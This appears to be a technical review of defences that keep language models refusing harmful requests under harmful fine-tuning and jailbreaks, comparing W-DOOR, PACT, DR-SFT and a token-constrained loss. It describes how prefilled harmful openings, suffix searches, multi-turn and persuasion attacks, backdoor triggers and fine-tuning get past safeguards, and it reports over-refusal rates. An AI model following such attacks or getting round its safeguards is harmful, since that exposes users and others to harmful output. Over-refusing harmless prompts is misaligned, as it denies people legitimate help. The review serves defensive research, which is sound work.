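Suppose 60 per cent of refusals in some context begin with "I" and 40 per cent with "However". Plain SFT would teach the model those proportions. With a weight of 1 for "I" and 2 for "However", the model would learn to begin with "However" 57 per cent of the time.

If a context has only one continuation in the data, the target is the same with any positive weight. Most contexts in a data set of 400 requests probably have only one, because every context includes the request. But the model generalises between similar contexts, so the shift should still appear to some extent across requests.

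For W-DOOR, one can say roughly where the target moves. The original model, which also serves as the reference, wrote the training refusals. After a plain request, the shares $q$ should therefore be close to the reference model's own probabilities, at least among refusals, and the target is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)^{1-1/\tau}\; \pi_{\text{DPO}}(v)^{1/\tau}$$

With $\tau = 5$, this is a mixture of four fifths reference model and one fifth DPO model on the logarithmic scale. With $\tau = 1$, it would be the DPO model itself. In this sense, the exponential weights do act much like a KL constraint, as Zhao and colleagues remark. They suggest this similarity is one reason W-DOOR loses so little general ability during long training.

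The argument fails after a harmful opening. Refusals there were put in when the data was constructed, and the reference model would rarely have written them, so $q$ no longer resembles the reference probabilities. The weights can then only shift probability among the refusals in the data. They can't restore the harmful continuation, because it never appears in the refusal data.

### Why almost any weights seem to work

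Zhao and colleagues tried several ways of turning the log-ratio into a weight. On Gemma-2-2B they used $\tau$ values of 2, 3, 5 and 10. On both models they replaced the reference model with a jailbroken one to sharpen the contrast, and they tried a sigmoid in place of the exponential:

$$w_t = \sigma\left( \gamma \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y^+_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+_t)} \right)$$

with $\gamma$ set to 1, 10 or 100. They tested each version on prefilled responses and concluded that robustness wasn't sensitive to the choice.

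The versions weight tokens very differently. With $\gamma = 1$, a token whose probability DPO left unchanged has a weight of 0.5, and no token's weight can exceed 1. With $\gamma = 100$, a token that the DPO model makes four per cent more likely gets 0.98 and one that it makes four per cent less likely gets 0.02, so tiny, presumably noisy differences determine which tokens the model trains on at all.

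The weights may work well as long as they favour tokens that the DPO model made more likely, which every version does. Developers then wouldn't have to tune $\tau$. But the result is also what one would expect if the weights hardly mattered. All weights approach 1 as $\tau$ grows, so if $\tau = 2$ and $\tau = 10$ give much the same robustness, the next step is to test whether equal weights would too.

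The Gemma results can't settle this because DOOR, with no weights, already let only 0.9 per cent of prefilled attacks through on that model, so any difference between better and worse weights would be hard to detect. The Llama-3-8B results are more informative, with average rates of 5.5 per cent for DOOR and 3.4 per cent for W-DOOR. The plotted rates for the different versions on Llama-3-8B range from about 3 to 8 per cent, depending partly on the length of the prefilled text. The experiment tests only $\tau = 5$.

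Comparing W-DOOR with DOOR doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the printed losses also differ in the NPO term. A proper control would set every weight in W-DOOR to 1 and leave its NPO term unchanged. A further run should shuffle the weights among the tokens of each refusal. Shuffling keeps their average and spread, so if robustness stayed the same, the gain couldn't come from finding the deciding tokens. Zhao and colleagues report neither run. Liu and colleagues did try equal weights and random weights for TIS-DPO.

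Other researchers could fill the gap with modest effort. *DOOR*, by wicai24 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, provides the data set and a Llama-3-8B model trained with exponential weights, and Zhao and colleagues have released their code. The shuffled run would need only a DPO model to compute the weights and one more training run of ten epochs on a few hundred examples.

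## Protecting refusal tokens during later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on new data can quickly erase refusals a model has learned. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then tested it on the plain requests in HEx-PHI. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two gradient steps, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six.

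The loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens of the harmful answers. A model that nearly always refuses gives those tokens very low probabilities, so the gradient on each token's logit has a magnitude close to 1. Fine-tuning also changed the model's predictions most at these positions, where safety training had previously changed them most.

Harmless data can do similar damage. Llama-2-7B-Chat tends to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the examples in many task data sets start directly with the answer, so the first tokens get large gradients here too. Ten steps on Samsum, a set of dialogues with summaries, raised the share of harmful answers to 22.1 per cent, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5 per cent. Qi and colleagues suggest that these early updates also affect the openings of refusals.

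### A separate brake for each token

Their constrained loss limits how far each token's probability can move:

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\left( \beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. Like DPO, the loss applies a sigmoid to a log-ratio against a reference model, but it has no rejected response, and each token has its own sigmoid and $\beta_t$. It is NPO with the sign reversed, applied one token at a time. Its updates therefore shrink as a token becomes more likely, whereas NPO's shrink as a response becomes less likely.

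If $r_t$ is the token's probability divided by its probability under the aligned model, the loss multiplies the token's ordinary SFT gradient by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\beta_t}}$$

Suppose the aligned model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 at the start of a response to a harmful request. The table shows the weight on the gradient for "Sure" as fine-tuning raises that probability.

| Probability of "Sure" | $\beta_t = 0.1$ | $\beta_t = 0.5$ | $\beta_t = 2$ |
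|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

This kind of saturation can also stop DPO from teaching a refusal, but here it is useful because it stops fine-tuning from teaching a harmful opening. Saturation on one token slows only that token's updates, so gains on routine tokens can't change how much the updates to a deciding token are slowed.

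As $\beta_t$ approaches zero, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, the SFT loss. When $\beta_t$ is very large, the loss approaches twice the amount by which the token's log-probability has fallen below the aligned model's, or zero if it hasn't fallen. Qi and colleagues prove that this limiting loss reaches its minimum only when the two models make identical predictions, provided that every token in the vocabulary can follow the same text in the data. Fine-tuning data usually contains just one continuation for each context. A model that has raised that continuation's probability then also has zero loss, so in practice the constraint mainly slows the model's drift from the aligned model and doesn't reverse it.

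Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 for the rest. At the first training step, all weights equal 1 whatever the value of $\beta_t$, so a few large steps could erase refusals before the constraint takes effect. They therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps (warm-up).

### The constraint and the warm-up

The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning. Identity shifting trains the model to adopt a completely obedient identity, and backdoor poisoning trains it to comply only when a trigger is present. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems.

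| Fine-tuning data | Plain SFT | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Identity shifting | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Samsum | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

Qi and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the constraint. This holds for the harmful examples and the backdoor, where warm-up alone did little, but not for Samsum, where warm-up alone achieved nearly the whole gain and the constraint alone achieved almost none. A developer who fine-tunes only on trusted, harmless data may therefore not need a token-level method.

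The position-dependent strengths matter for balancing safety and learning. With $\beta_t = 0.1$ everywhere, the model gave harmful answers 86.2 per cent of the time after training on the harmful examples. With $\beta_t = 2$ everywhere, the rate was 0.5 per cent, but after fine-tuning on GSM8K the model solved only 2.1 per cent of the problems, compared with 41.7 per cent after plain SFT. With the position-dependent strengths it solved 37.4 per cent, so even a constraint on five tokens reduced accuracy somewhat. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT showed no such loss on GSM8K.

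*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results with the same loss. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 25.2 per cent of requests after harmful fine-tuning and 20.0 per cent after fine-tuning on Samsum. Both figures are close to what Qi and colleagues got without warm-up, so a difference in the learning-rate schedule could explain much of the gap.

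### Harm beyond the first five tokens

A position-based rule fails when the harmful text comes later in the answer. An and colleagues tested training examples that hide harmful content inside otherwise useful answers. When the useful part came from Samsum, the constrained loss lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers only from 77.2 to 74.7 per cent. The constraint is weak after the fifth token. At $\beta_t = 0.1$, a token that has become a hundred times more likely still gets 77 per cent of its ordinary gradient.

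Their own method, DR-SFT, sets the strength by comparing the aligned model with a copy that they had deliberately made harmful. At the small $\beta$ they use, the weight on a training token comes to roughly

$$w_t \approx \min\left(1,\; \frac{2\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t) + \pi_{\text{harmful}}(y_t)}\right)$$

If the aligned model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the harmful copy gives it 0.5, the weight is 0.004. This weighting works from the first step, before the probabilities have changed. The contrast between the two models was strongest early in harmful answers, which supports the position rule for ordinary harmful data.

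DR-SFT lowered the rate to 2.1 per cent after plain harmful fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only to 48.7 per cent on the hidden version with Samsum. It can also miss kinds of harm that the harmful copy was not trained on, because the two models may then assign similar probabilities. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) instead takes its token-level signal from a guardrail model that assesses how the risk changes during a response.

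### PACT: holding a list of tokens

In PACT, Wang and colleagues fine-tune a model while constraining the same 50 refusal-related tokens at every position of a response. They compile a new list of tokens for each model. The top ten for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include "I", "can", "'t", "fulfill" and "assist", but also "that", "with", "is" and the marker that ends a response.

Let $d(v)$ be the average increase in token $v$'s probability from the base model to the aligned model. PACT multiplies the aligned model's probability for each listed token by $d(v)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives a target distribution. The training loss is the SFT loss plus 3 times the KL divergence between this target and the fine-tuned model's probabilities on the same list.

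The target weights the aligned model's probability for each token by $d(v)$. If the aligned model gives "I" twice the probability of "that", and $d(v)$ is three times as large for "I", the target makes "I" six times as likely as "that". PACT therefore pushes the model further towards the tokens that safety training favoured most than safety training itself did.

The term may also let fine-tuning make all 50 listed tokens much less likely without penalty. This would be possible if PACT rescales the fine-tuned model's probabilities within the list too, because the term would then constrain only the proportions among those tokens. Wang and colleagues found that the average logit of the listed tokens at the first four positions declined, but far less than under plain SFT.

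Copying the aligned model's predictions would preserve little on harmful training examples, because that model is less likely to refuse once a harmful answer has begun. PACT therefore mixes in the logits that the aligned model produces when given the response so far without the request. The share of these logits depends on how widely each model spreads its probability over the list. Near the start of a response, the share always lies between 27 and 73 per cent, because the formula applies a sigmoid to a difference that lies between −1 and 1. It decays later in the response, so PACT also includes a rule based on position.

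#### Results with 10 per cent harmful data

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones. The tasks were GSM8K and AGNEWS, which involves sorting news articles by topic. The table's last three columns give the percentage of harmful answers on three sets of requests. Lisa, an earlier defence, alternates between task data and safety data and penalises large changes to the model's weights.

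| Task | Training | Task accuracy | StrongReject | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 73.4 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| | Plain SFT | 75.6 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 87.0 |
| | Constrained loss | 77.6 | 61.3 | 38.4 | 78.5 |
| | PACT | 75.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| AGNEWS | None | 75.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| | SFT with 500 added safe examples | 90.8 | 15.7 | 46.0 | 84.5 |
| | Lisa | 79.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
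| | PACT | 87.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

PACT kept the model about as safe as it was before fine-tuning, but its AGNEWS accuracy was 3 points lower than with SFT on added safe data. Lisa also kept the model safe, but the model hardly learned the task. On HarmBench, PACT made the model safer than before fine-tuning, which is consistent with training towards a target that exaggerates the aligned model's preferences. The same exaggeration could cause over-refusal, which these experiments wouldn't reveal because they measured only task accuracy and harmful answers.

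The constrained loss did much worse here than in the original experiments, perhaps partly because training lasted longer. These runs took about 7,500 steps, whereas Qi and colleagues took about 50 to make 25 passes through 100 harmful examples. The loss slows changes to a token's probability but never stops them completely. Under simple gradient descent, the probability of a very unlikely token would grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps at $\beta_t = 2$, but with the square of the number of steps at $\beta_t = 0.5$, the value for the first token.

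PACT takes about 1.6 times as long as plain SFT and 1.8 times as much memory.

#### How much the choice of tokens contributes

An ablation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AGNEWS added the parts of PACT one at a time. With a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary, the model gave harmful answers to 73.0 per cent of HarmBench requests. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered this to 69.0 per cent, and weighting them by $d(v)$ lowered it to 51.5 per cent. Mixing in the logits computed without the request produced the largest drop, to 10.5 per cent. Adding the decay by position, which completes PACT, raised the rate to 13.5 per cent. A run that combined the mixed logits with a penalty on the whole vocabulary would show how much of PACT's success depends on restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens.

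Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, give another reason to doubt that the particular tokens matter so much. Their method penalises the squared change in the logits of a few refusal words at every position. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, applying the penalty to "I" alone or "cannot" alone reduced the rate of harmful answers from 62.3 per cent to zero. In a test on the harmless Alpaca data, however, applying it to randomly chosen tokens also made the model safer.

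Bach and Tran suggest that preserving almost any token-level information from the original model may help, but they are unsure why. The logits are all computed from the same hidden embedding, so fixing even a few arbitrary ones limits how that embedding can move. The penalty might therefore protect refusals simply by keeping the whole model closer to its starting point.

### Position or token

A list of tokens could have an advantage when training examples have misleading openings. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of opening by adding examples that began with "I'm sorry, I can't help you." and could turn harmful afterwards. PACT's rate on HarmBench rose from 1.5 per cent without the sentence to 5.5 per cent with it, while plain SFT stayed at about 95 per cent. The test didn't include the constrained loss, which would probably do badly because its strong part would cover little more than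 half of that sentence and none of the harmful text.

A list of refusal tokens misses refusals that use other words or languages, and it constrains "that" and "is" in harmless answers, where they have nothing to do with refusing. A position rule needs no list and covers any wording at the start of a response, but it treats harmless new openings the same as harmful ones. Comparing two models in context, as DR-SFT does, avoids both problems in principle, but it requires building a harmful model that covers the relevant kinds of harm.

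### Resistance to fine-tuning and to jailbreaks

A jailbreak changes the model's input, while harmful fine-tuning changes the model itself, after which plain requests may be enough to get harmful answers. Resistance to one doesn't imply resistance to the other. Qi and colleagues tested this with the version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had trained to refuse after harmful openings. It resisted nearly all prefilled responses, but after plain SFT on the 100 harmful examples it gave harmful answers to 55.2 per cent of requests. This was lower than the original model's 88.9 per cent but far from safe, and the backdoor still worked 80.0 per cent of the time. The earlier training helped much more when the fine-tuning data was harmless. After fine-tuning on Samsum, the rate of harmful answers was 2.1 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent for the original model.

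A constraint that keeps a model close to its aligned version would probably also preserve that version's weaknesses. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat is vulnerable to prefilled responses, and the constrained loss doesn't train it to return to refusing. Using both methods together didn't protect consistently better against fine-tuning than the constraint alone. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the rate was 5.2 per cent with both methods and 4.6 per cent with the constraint alone.

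The two properties also protect against different people. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose a constrained loss on its customers, but someone who has downloaded an open model can use plain SFT instead, so the constraint offers no protection against them.

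## What the experiments show about jailbreak resistance

Zhao and colleagues trained models with SFT, DPO, DOOR and W-DOOR on the same requests and then attacked them with several jailbreaks. In most of the tests, the attacks succeeded least often against W-DOOR. However, plain SFT achieved most of W-DOOR's improvement over DPO against prefilled responses, and adding the weights to DOOR made a measurable difference in at most two tests.

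### The main comparison

Each run trained the released chat version of Llama-3-8B or Gemma-2-2B for ten epochs on the 400 refusal pairs and 400 harmless examples. Of the harmful requests, 180 came from SORRY-Bench and 220 from HEx-PHI. "SFT" here means training on refusals that follow harmful openings, the method of Qi and colleagues.

Zhao and colleagues tested prefilled responses on SORRY-Bench requests held out of training, supplying between 3 and 25 tokens of a harmful answer. The suffix attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, used the 400 HarmBench requests, and the multi-turn attack was Crescendo.

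The experiments also included a public version of Llama-3-8B already trained with representation rerouting. This method trains a model to divert its internal activations when they begin to represent harmful text, so that a harmful answer can't continue normally.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The last column is accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense.

| Model | Training | Prefilled | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn | HellaSwag |
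|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 | 57.7 |
| | SFT | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 | 56.4 |
| | DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 | 56.4 |
| | DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 | 56.5 |
| | W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 | 57.3 |
| | Representation rerouting | 33.8 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 34.6 | 19.0 | 9.8 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| | SFT | 1.0 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 50.5 | 51.3 |
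| | DPO | 6.0 | 14.8 | 4.8 | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| | DOOR | 0.9 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 52.5 | 50.4 |
| | W-DOOR | 0.5 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 34.7 | 50.7 |

On Llama, prefilled responses succeeded 17.6 percentage points less often against W-DOOR than against DPO. Replacing DPO with SFT accounts for 13.9 of those points, adding NPO for 1.6, and moving from DOOR to W-DOOR for 2.1. DPO's results under this attack were closer to those of NPO alone, which never trains the model to refuse. This supports the claim that DPO mostly learned to avoid the recorded harmful answers. The gap may partly reflect the settings, since a $\beta$ of 0.5 makes DPO saturate early and the unscaled DPO loss gave the safety data less initial influence.

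SFT's large advantage over DPO with prefilled responses hardly carried over to the suffix attacks. SFT did slightly worse than DPO under GCG on both models, and beat it by more than a fraction of a point only under AutoDAN on Gemma. DOOR beat DPO in all four combinations of attack and model, by 3.3 to 4.3 points, and clearly beat SFT in three. The suffix-attack results are therefore the best evidence in this experiment for training refusal and unlearning as separate objectives.

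Zhao and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the ranking of methods is consistent across attacks, or their conclusion that resistance to prefilled responses is a reliable measure of overall robustness. On Gemma, DPO was the weakest of the four methods against prefilled responses but resisted multi-turn attacks better than SFT and DOOR did. Representation rerouting was the weakest trained model in the table against prefilled responses and the strongest against every other attack, so a developer who chose a method by its result with prefilled responses would have rejected it.

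How much DPO reduces general ability also depends on the model. On Gemma, it lowered the HellaSwag score by 5.8 points, about twice as much as the other methods did. On Llama, SFT, DPO and DOOR each lowered the score by a little over one point, and W-DOOR lowered it by 0.4.

### The step from DOOR to W-DOOR

If two methods have success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ requests each, the difference between them has a 95 per cent margin of roughly

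$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Two equally good methods would differ by more than this only about one time in twenty. The next table applies the formula to the step that introduces the weights. A negative change means W-DOOR did better.

| Model | Attack | DOOR | W-DOOR | Change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Prefilled | 5.5 | 3.4 | −2.1 | 1.2 to 3.5 |
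| | GCG | 9.3 | 9.3 | 0 | 4.0 |
| | AutoDAN | 9.5 | 8.8 | −0.7 | 4.0 |
| | Multi-turn | 48.9 | 44.7 | −4.2 | 14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Prefilled | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 to 1.4 |
| | GCG | 10.6 | 10.3 | −0.3 | 4.2 |
| | AutoDAN | 1.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 1.8 |
| | Multi-turn | 52.5 | 34.7 | −17.8 | 13 |

The margins for prefilled responses are ranges because each request appears with eight different lengths of harmful text. SORRY-Bench has 450 requests, 270 of them outside the training data. If the eight results for each request were independent, there would be 2,160 separate trials, and the drop on Llama would be well outside the margin. If each request had the same result at every length, there would in effect be only 270 trials, and the drop could be chance. The effective number of trials is presumably between these two.

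The weights made no detectable difference to the suffix attacks on either model. A true effect of two or three points could have gone unnoticed, but the observed changes were all below one point.

The drop in multi-turn attack success on Gemma is the only large effect. The paper lists 68 conversations for Gemma, but none of the five printed rates can come from 68. All five equal a whole number out of 101, so the margin above uses that figure. The Llama rates fit the 94 conversations listed. With eight comparisons, the chance that at least one would look this striking if the weights had no effect is about 7 per cent. Comparing W-DOOR with DOOR also makes W-DOOR look slightly better, because DOOR had the highest attack success rate of the four trained models. W-DOOR's rate is 9.9 points lower than DPO's on the same conversations, which is within the margin of 13.

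These margins account only for the choice of test requests. A second training run with the same loss would give somewhat different rates, and Zhao and colleagues report only one run per method. However, all methods were tested on the same requests, so comparing results request by request could detect smaller differences than the formula allows.

Even a real difference between DOOR and W-DOOR could come from the changed NPO term instead of the weights.

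### Multi-turn attacks

All the methods in the main comparison offered much less protection when the request was spread over a conversation. The Llama model trained with DPO gave harmful answers exactly as often as the original model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the refusal training contained no multi-turn or long conversations.

The test conversations came from running Crescendo against the original model and keeping those that ended in a harmful answer. Each trained model then received the recorded conversation, including the original model's replies, and wrote only the last response. When the original models were tested again in the same way, they gave harmful answers in only just over half of the conversations. Random sampling and a judge with a different standard from Crescendo's own probably each explain some of this. Either way, the outcome of a single conversation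 is unreliable, which is a problem when there are only about a hundred of them.

Using recorded conversations weakens the attack because the attacker can't adapt to the trained model. But it also helps the attacker, because the trained model can't refuse in the second or third turn, when a refusal might have ended the attack early.

Zhao and colleagues also report that W-DOOR resisted jailbreaks better in longer conversations, while the other methods tended to do worse as the number of turns increased. They speculate that the token weights make the model more likely to refuse after longer harmful text. Only 17 of the 94 Llama conversations had six or more turns, and only four had eight or more, so the trend could easily be noise.

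### How unfamiliar the attacks were

Zhao and colleagues are right to call the suffix tests out-of-distribution, because the trained models had seen neither the requests nor this kind of attack. DOOR and W-DOOR cut GCG's success rate by about 70 per cent on Llama and by a little under half on Gemma, a meaningful reduction for 400 training pairs.

However, GCG and AutoDAN search for suffixes that work on a particular model. Zhao and colleagues ran both against the original model, then reused the suffixes on every trained one, so their tests measure whether an old attack still works after training. An attacker who has downloaded the W-DOOR model can run the search on that model instead, and would probably succeed more often.

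Part of the drop may also come from reusing old suffixes, since a suffix tuned to one set of weights can stop working when the weights change, whether or not the model has become better at refusing. Training for ten epochs on harmless examples alone would have shown how much of the drop this explains. Without that control, the comparison between training methods is more informative than the comparison with the original model, though a method that changes the weights more could still have an advantage.

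Suffix attacks try to make the model begin with a compliant opening, and harmful-opening augmentation trains the model to recover from one. Zhao and colleagues give this as the reason that resistance carries over to suffix attacks. The tests therefore provide little evidence about attacks that work in other ways. Xie and colleagues, who propose a rival method, describe Qi and colleagues' augmentation as less effective against unseen attacks.

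The model may have already seen the multi-turn requests in training. The conversations were based on 180 SORRY-Bench requests, and the training data also contained 180 SORRY-Bench requests. The paper describes both sets as evaluation data, so they may overlap.

### Representation rerouting

Multi-turn attacks succeeded 21.3 per cent of the time against representation rerouting and 44.7 per cent of the time against W-DOOR, a difference well beyond the margin of 13 points. Representation rerouting also stopped AutoDAN completely, and GCG succeeded half as often against it as against W-DOOR. These results make it hard to argue that weighted refusal training is the best available defence against jailbreaks in general.

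Its lead on the suffix attacks is partly due to its training data. Zhao and colleagues note that its developers trained it on harmful answers in the style of HarmBench, so the HarmBench requests were more familiar to it than to the other models. This familiarity can't explain its lead on the multi-turn attacks, whose requests came from SORRY-Bench. According to Xie and colleagues, the method also tends to make models produce gibberish. A judge would count gibberish as a failed attack, although a clear refusal would serve a user better.

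Attacks that prefill the response succeed 33.8 per cent of the time, which is a clear weakness. The two approaches seem to protect against different attacks, so combining them would be a natural next experiment.

Zhao and colleagues tested another public model, which its developers had trained to keep its safeguards when someone fine-tunes it. AutoDAN succeeded against this model 57.8 per cent of the time, almost three times as often as against the original model, so here too the resistance to fine-tuning didn't protect against jailbreaks.

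### Changes inside the models

W-DOOR moved the model's predictions on harmful requests further from the original model's than the other methods did, as measured by KL divergence on the training data. Zhao and colleagues found that this distance correlated with resistance to prefilled responses. They conclude that a model must move further from its unaligned version to become more robust.

Distance from the original model can't by itself protect a model. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model with plain gradient ascent on harmful answers, it wrote complete gibberish and presumably also ended up very far from the original. The direction of the change must matter. The correlation also comes from a handful of models and was measured on the examples they were trained on. A loss that pushes harder on those examples will increase the KL divergence there, whatever its effect on new requests.

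The paper's other evidence is a t-SNE plot of Gemma's activations at layer 16 for safe and harmful responses. t-SNE draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and is designed to keep similar points together. The two groups are more clearly separated in the W-DOOR model than in the original, while the DPO model looks much like the original. But t-SNE doesn't preserve distances between groups, so the plot doesn't measure how far apart they are in the model.

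A clearer separation may not be necessary, because the classifier results of Zhang, Estornell and colleagues suggest that an ordinary Gemma model already represents the harm in answers it continues to write.

### How long to train

Gemma gained most of its resistance to prefilled responses in the first of ten epochs. General ability usually fell in that epoch and then recovered, sometimes to above its starting point. Zhao and colleagues attribute the recovery to the harmless examples, which have more influence once the safety loss is small. Most methods reached their best balance between robustness and ability within three epochs.

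Further training harmed DPO most, reducing its general ability more than that of the SFT-based methods. W-DOOR stayed close to its best balance for the longest. By the tenth epoch, however, all four trained Gemma models scored below the original model on HellaSwag, so the main table compares models that had trained for longer than was useful. DPO would probably look better on general ability if each method were compared at its best epoch.

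### An outside test of W-DOOR

In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B with W-DOOR, using Zhao and colleagues' published settings, as a baseline for their own method. Their method switches off the neurons that contribute most to safety, a few at a time, while training the model with DPO, then restores them at the end. The aim is to spread refusal over more of the network.

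The experiments tested the models with ten of SORRY-Bench's methods for rewriting a request, each applied to 440 harmful requests. Six change the wording or frame the request as role play, and the other four use persuasion, for example by citing an authority or misrepresenting the purpose. The first six succeeded against the original Gemma about 26 per cent of the time on average, and the four persuasion methods about 65 per cent.

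| Model | Average success, ten attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma-2-2B | 41.58% | 2% |
| W-DOOR | 35.36% | 9% |
| Addition by Subtraction | 13.24% | 4% |

W-DOOR's reduction of 6.2 points is probably real but small. A small reduction is to be expected if W-DOOR mainly teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. A persuasive request contains no harmful opening, and if the model doesn't detect that the request is harmful, nothing prompts it to refuse, either at the start or partway through its answer.

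Dashtbani and Dmitrienko benefit if the baseline does badly in this test, although using the published settings on a model from the original paper is a fair way to run it. They report only the average for W-DOOR, so its effect on persuasion attacks can't be separated from its effect on rewording attacks. They also didn't run DOOR or DPO on these ten attacks, so the contribution of the token weights is unknown.

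It is also unclear which data they used for W-DOOR. If they used the original training set, it included 180 SORRY-Bench requests, many of which must also have been in the test, so the true figure for new requests would be worse than 35 per cent. Their W-DOOR model seems to differ from the original, because its HellaSwag score rose from 60.3 to 64.9, whereas the score for the same model fell in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Hu and colleagues' much lower rates on SORRY-Bench with Alignment-Weighted DPO aren't comparable, because they first trained their models on 20,000 examples with reasoning.

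Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran plain DPO in one comparison, on their own data and with a $\beta$ of 0.1. The attack was TwinBreak, which deletes neurons from a model to remove its refusals. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be to someone with harmful intentions. The average was 0.71 for the original model, 0.62 for W-DOOR and 0.52 for plain DPO. Plain DPO also refused slightly fewer harmless prompts, 7 per cent compared with 9 for W-DOOR. W-DOOR therefore has no clear advantage over plain DPO here, but the evidence is weak because the training data differed and TwinBreak alters the model instead of the request.

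On Llama-3-8B, representation rerouting reduced the average success rate of the same ten attacks from 48.3 to 16.1 per cent, which is consistent with its strong results against multi-turn and suffix attacks.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Zhao and colleagues report a refusal rate of 42.2 per cent on XSTest for the original Gemma-2-2B, while Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report 2 per cent for the same model. Ordinary differences in judging would not explain so large a gap. Zhao and colleagues probably also counted refusals of unsafe prompts.

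XSTest contains 250 safe prompts and, for contrast, 200 unsafe ones. Zhao and colleagues describe their test set as 350 safe prompts, more than XSTest has. All twelve rates they report match a whole number of prompts out of 450, the size of the full set, and several can't come from 350 or 250. Over all 450 prompts, a model that refused every unsafe prompt and no safe one would score 44.4 per cent, close to most of their results.

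Converted into refusals out of 450, the rates are:

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 184 | 190 |
| SFT | 178 | 180 |
| DPO | 205 | 197 |
| DOOR | 183 | 183 |
| W-DOOR | 198 | 198 |

If the original Gemma refused 2 per cent of the safe prompts, as in the other test, those would account for 5 of its 190 refusals. It would then have refused 185 unsafe prompts, or 92.5 per cent of the unsafe set, which is plausible for a model with safety training.

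If this reading is correct, we can't tell from the figures how often a model refused harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues interpret W-DOOR's higher rate as over-refusal and suggest that it comes from emphasising the switch to a refusal too strongly. But W-DOOR's 14 additional refusals on Llama and 8 on Gemma may all have been correct. If they were all mistakes and nothing else changed, over-refusal rose by 5.6 points on Llama and 3.2 on Gemma. We can be sure that a model refused safe prompts only for DPO on Llama, which refused 205 prompts. Only 200 prompts were unsafe, so at least five of those it refused were safe.

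The same doubt applies to the slight fall after SFT with harmful openings. The model may have refused fewer unsafe prompts, so the fall doesn't establish that the openings avoid causing over-refusal. Zhao and colleagues also found that the refusal rate on XSTest tended to fall during longer training while resistance to prefilled responses improved. They conclude that there is no clear trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but they would need to count refusals of safe prompts separately to support this.

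Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used only safe prompts, so their figures are easier to interpret. W-DOOR refused 9 of 100 prompts and the original model refused 2, a difference close to the limit of what chance could produce. Their own method had an advantage on this test because they had reserved the other 150 safe prompts for training, although they do not make clear whether the Gemma run included them.

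Other methods make models refuse harmless prompts much more often. In the same study, the method of Xie and colleagues, which also trains refusals after harmful openings, lowered the average success rate of the ten attacks on Llama-3-8B to 21.8 per cent, but raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 5 to 48 per cent. The original W-DOOR experiment couldn't have distinguished such a model from one that had become better at refusing unsafe prompts.

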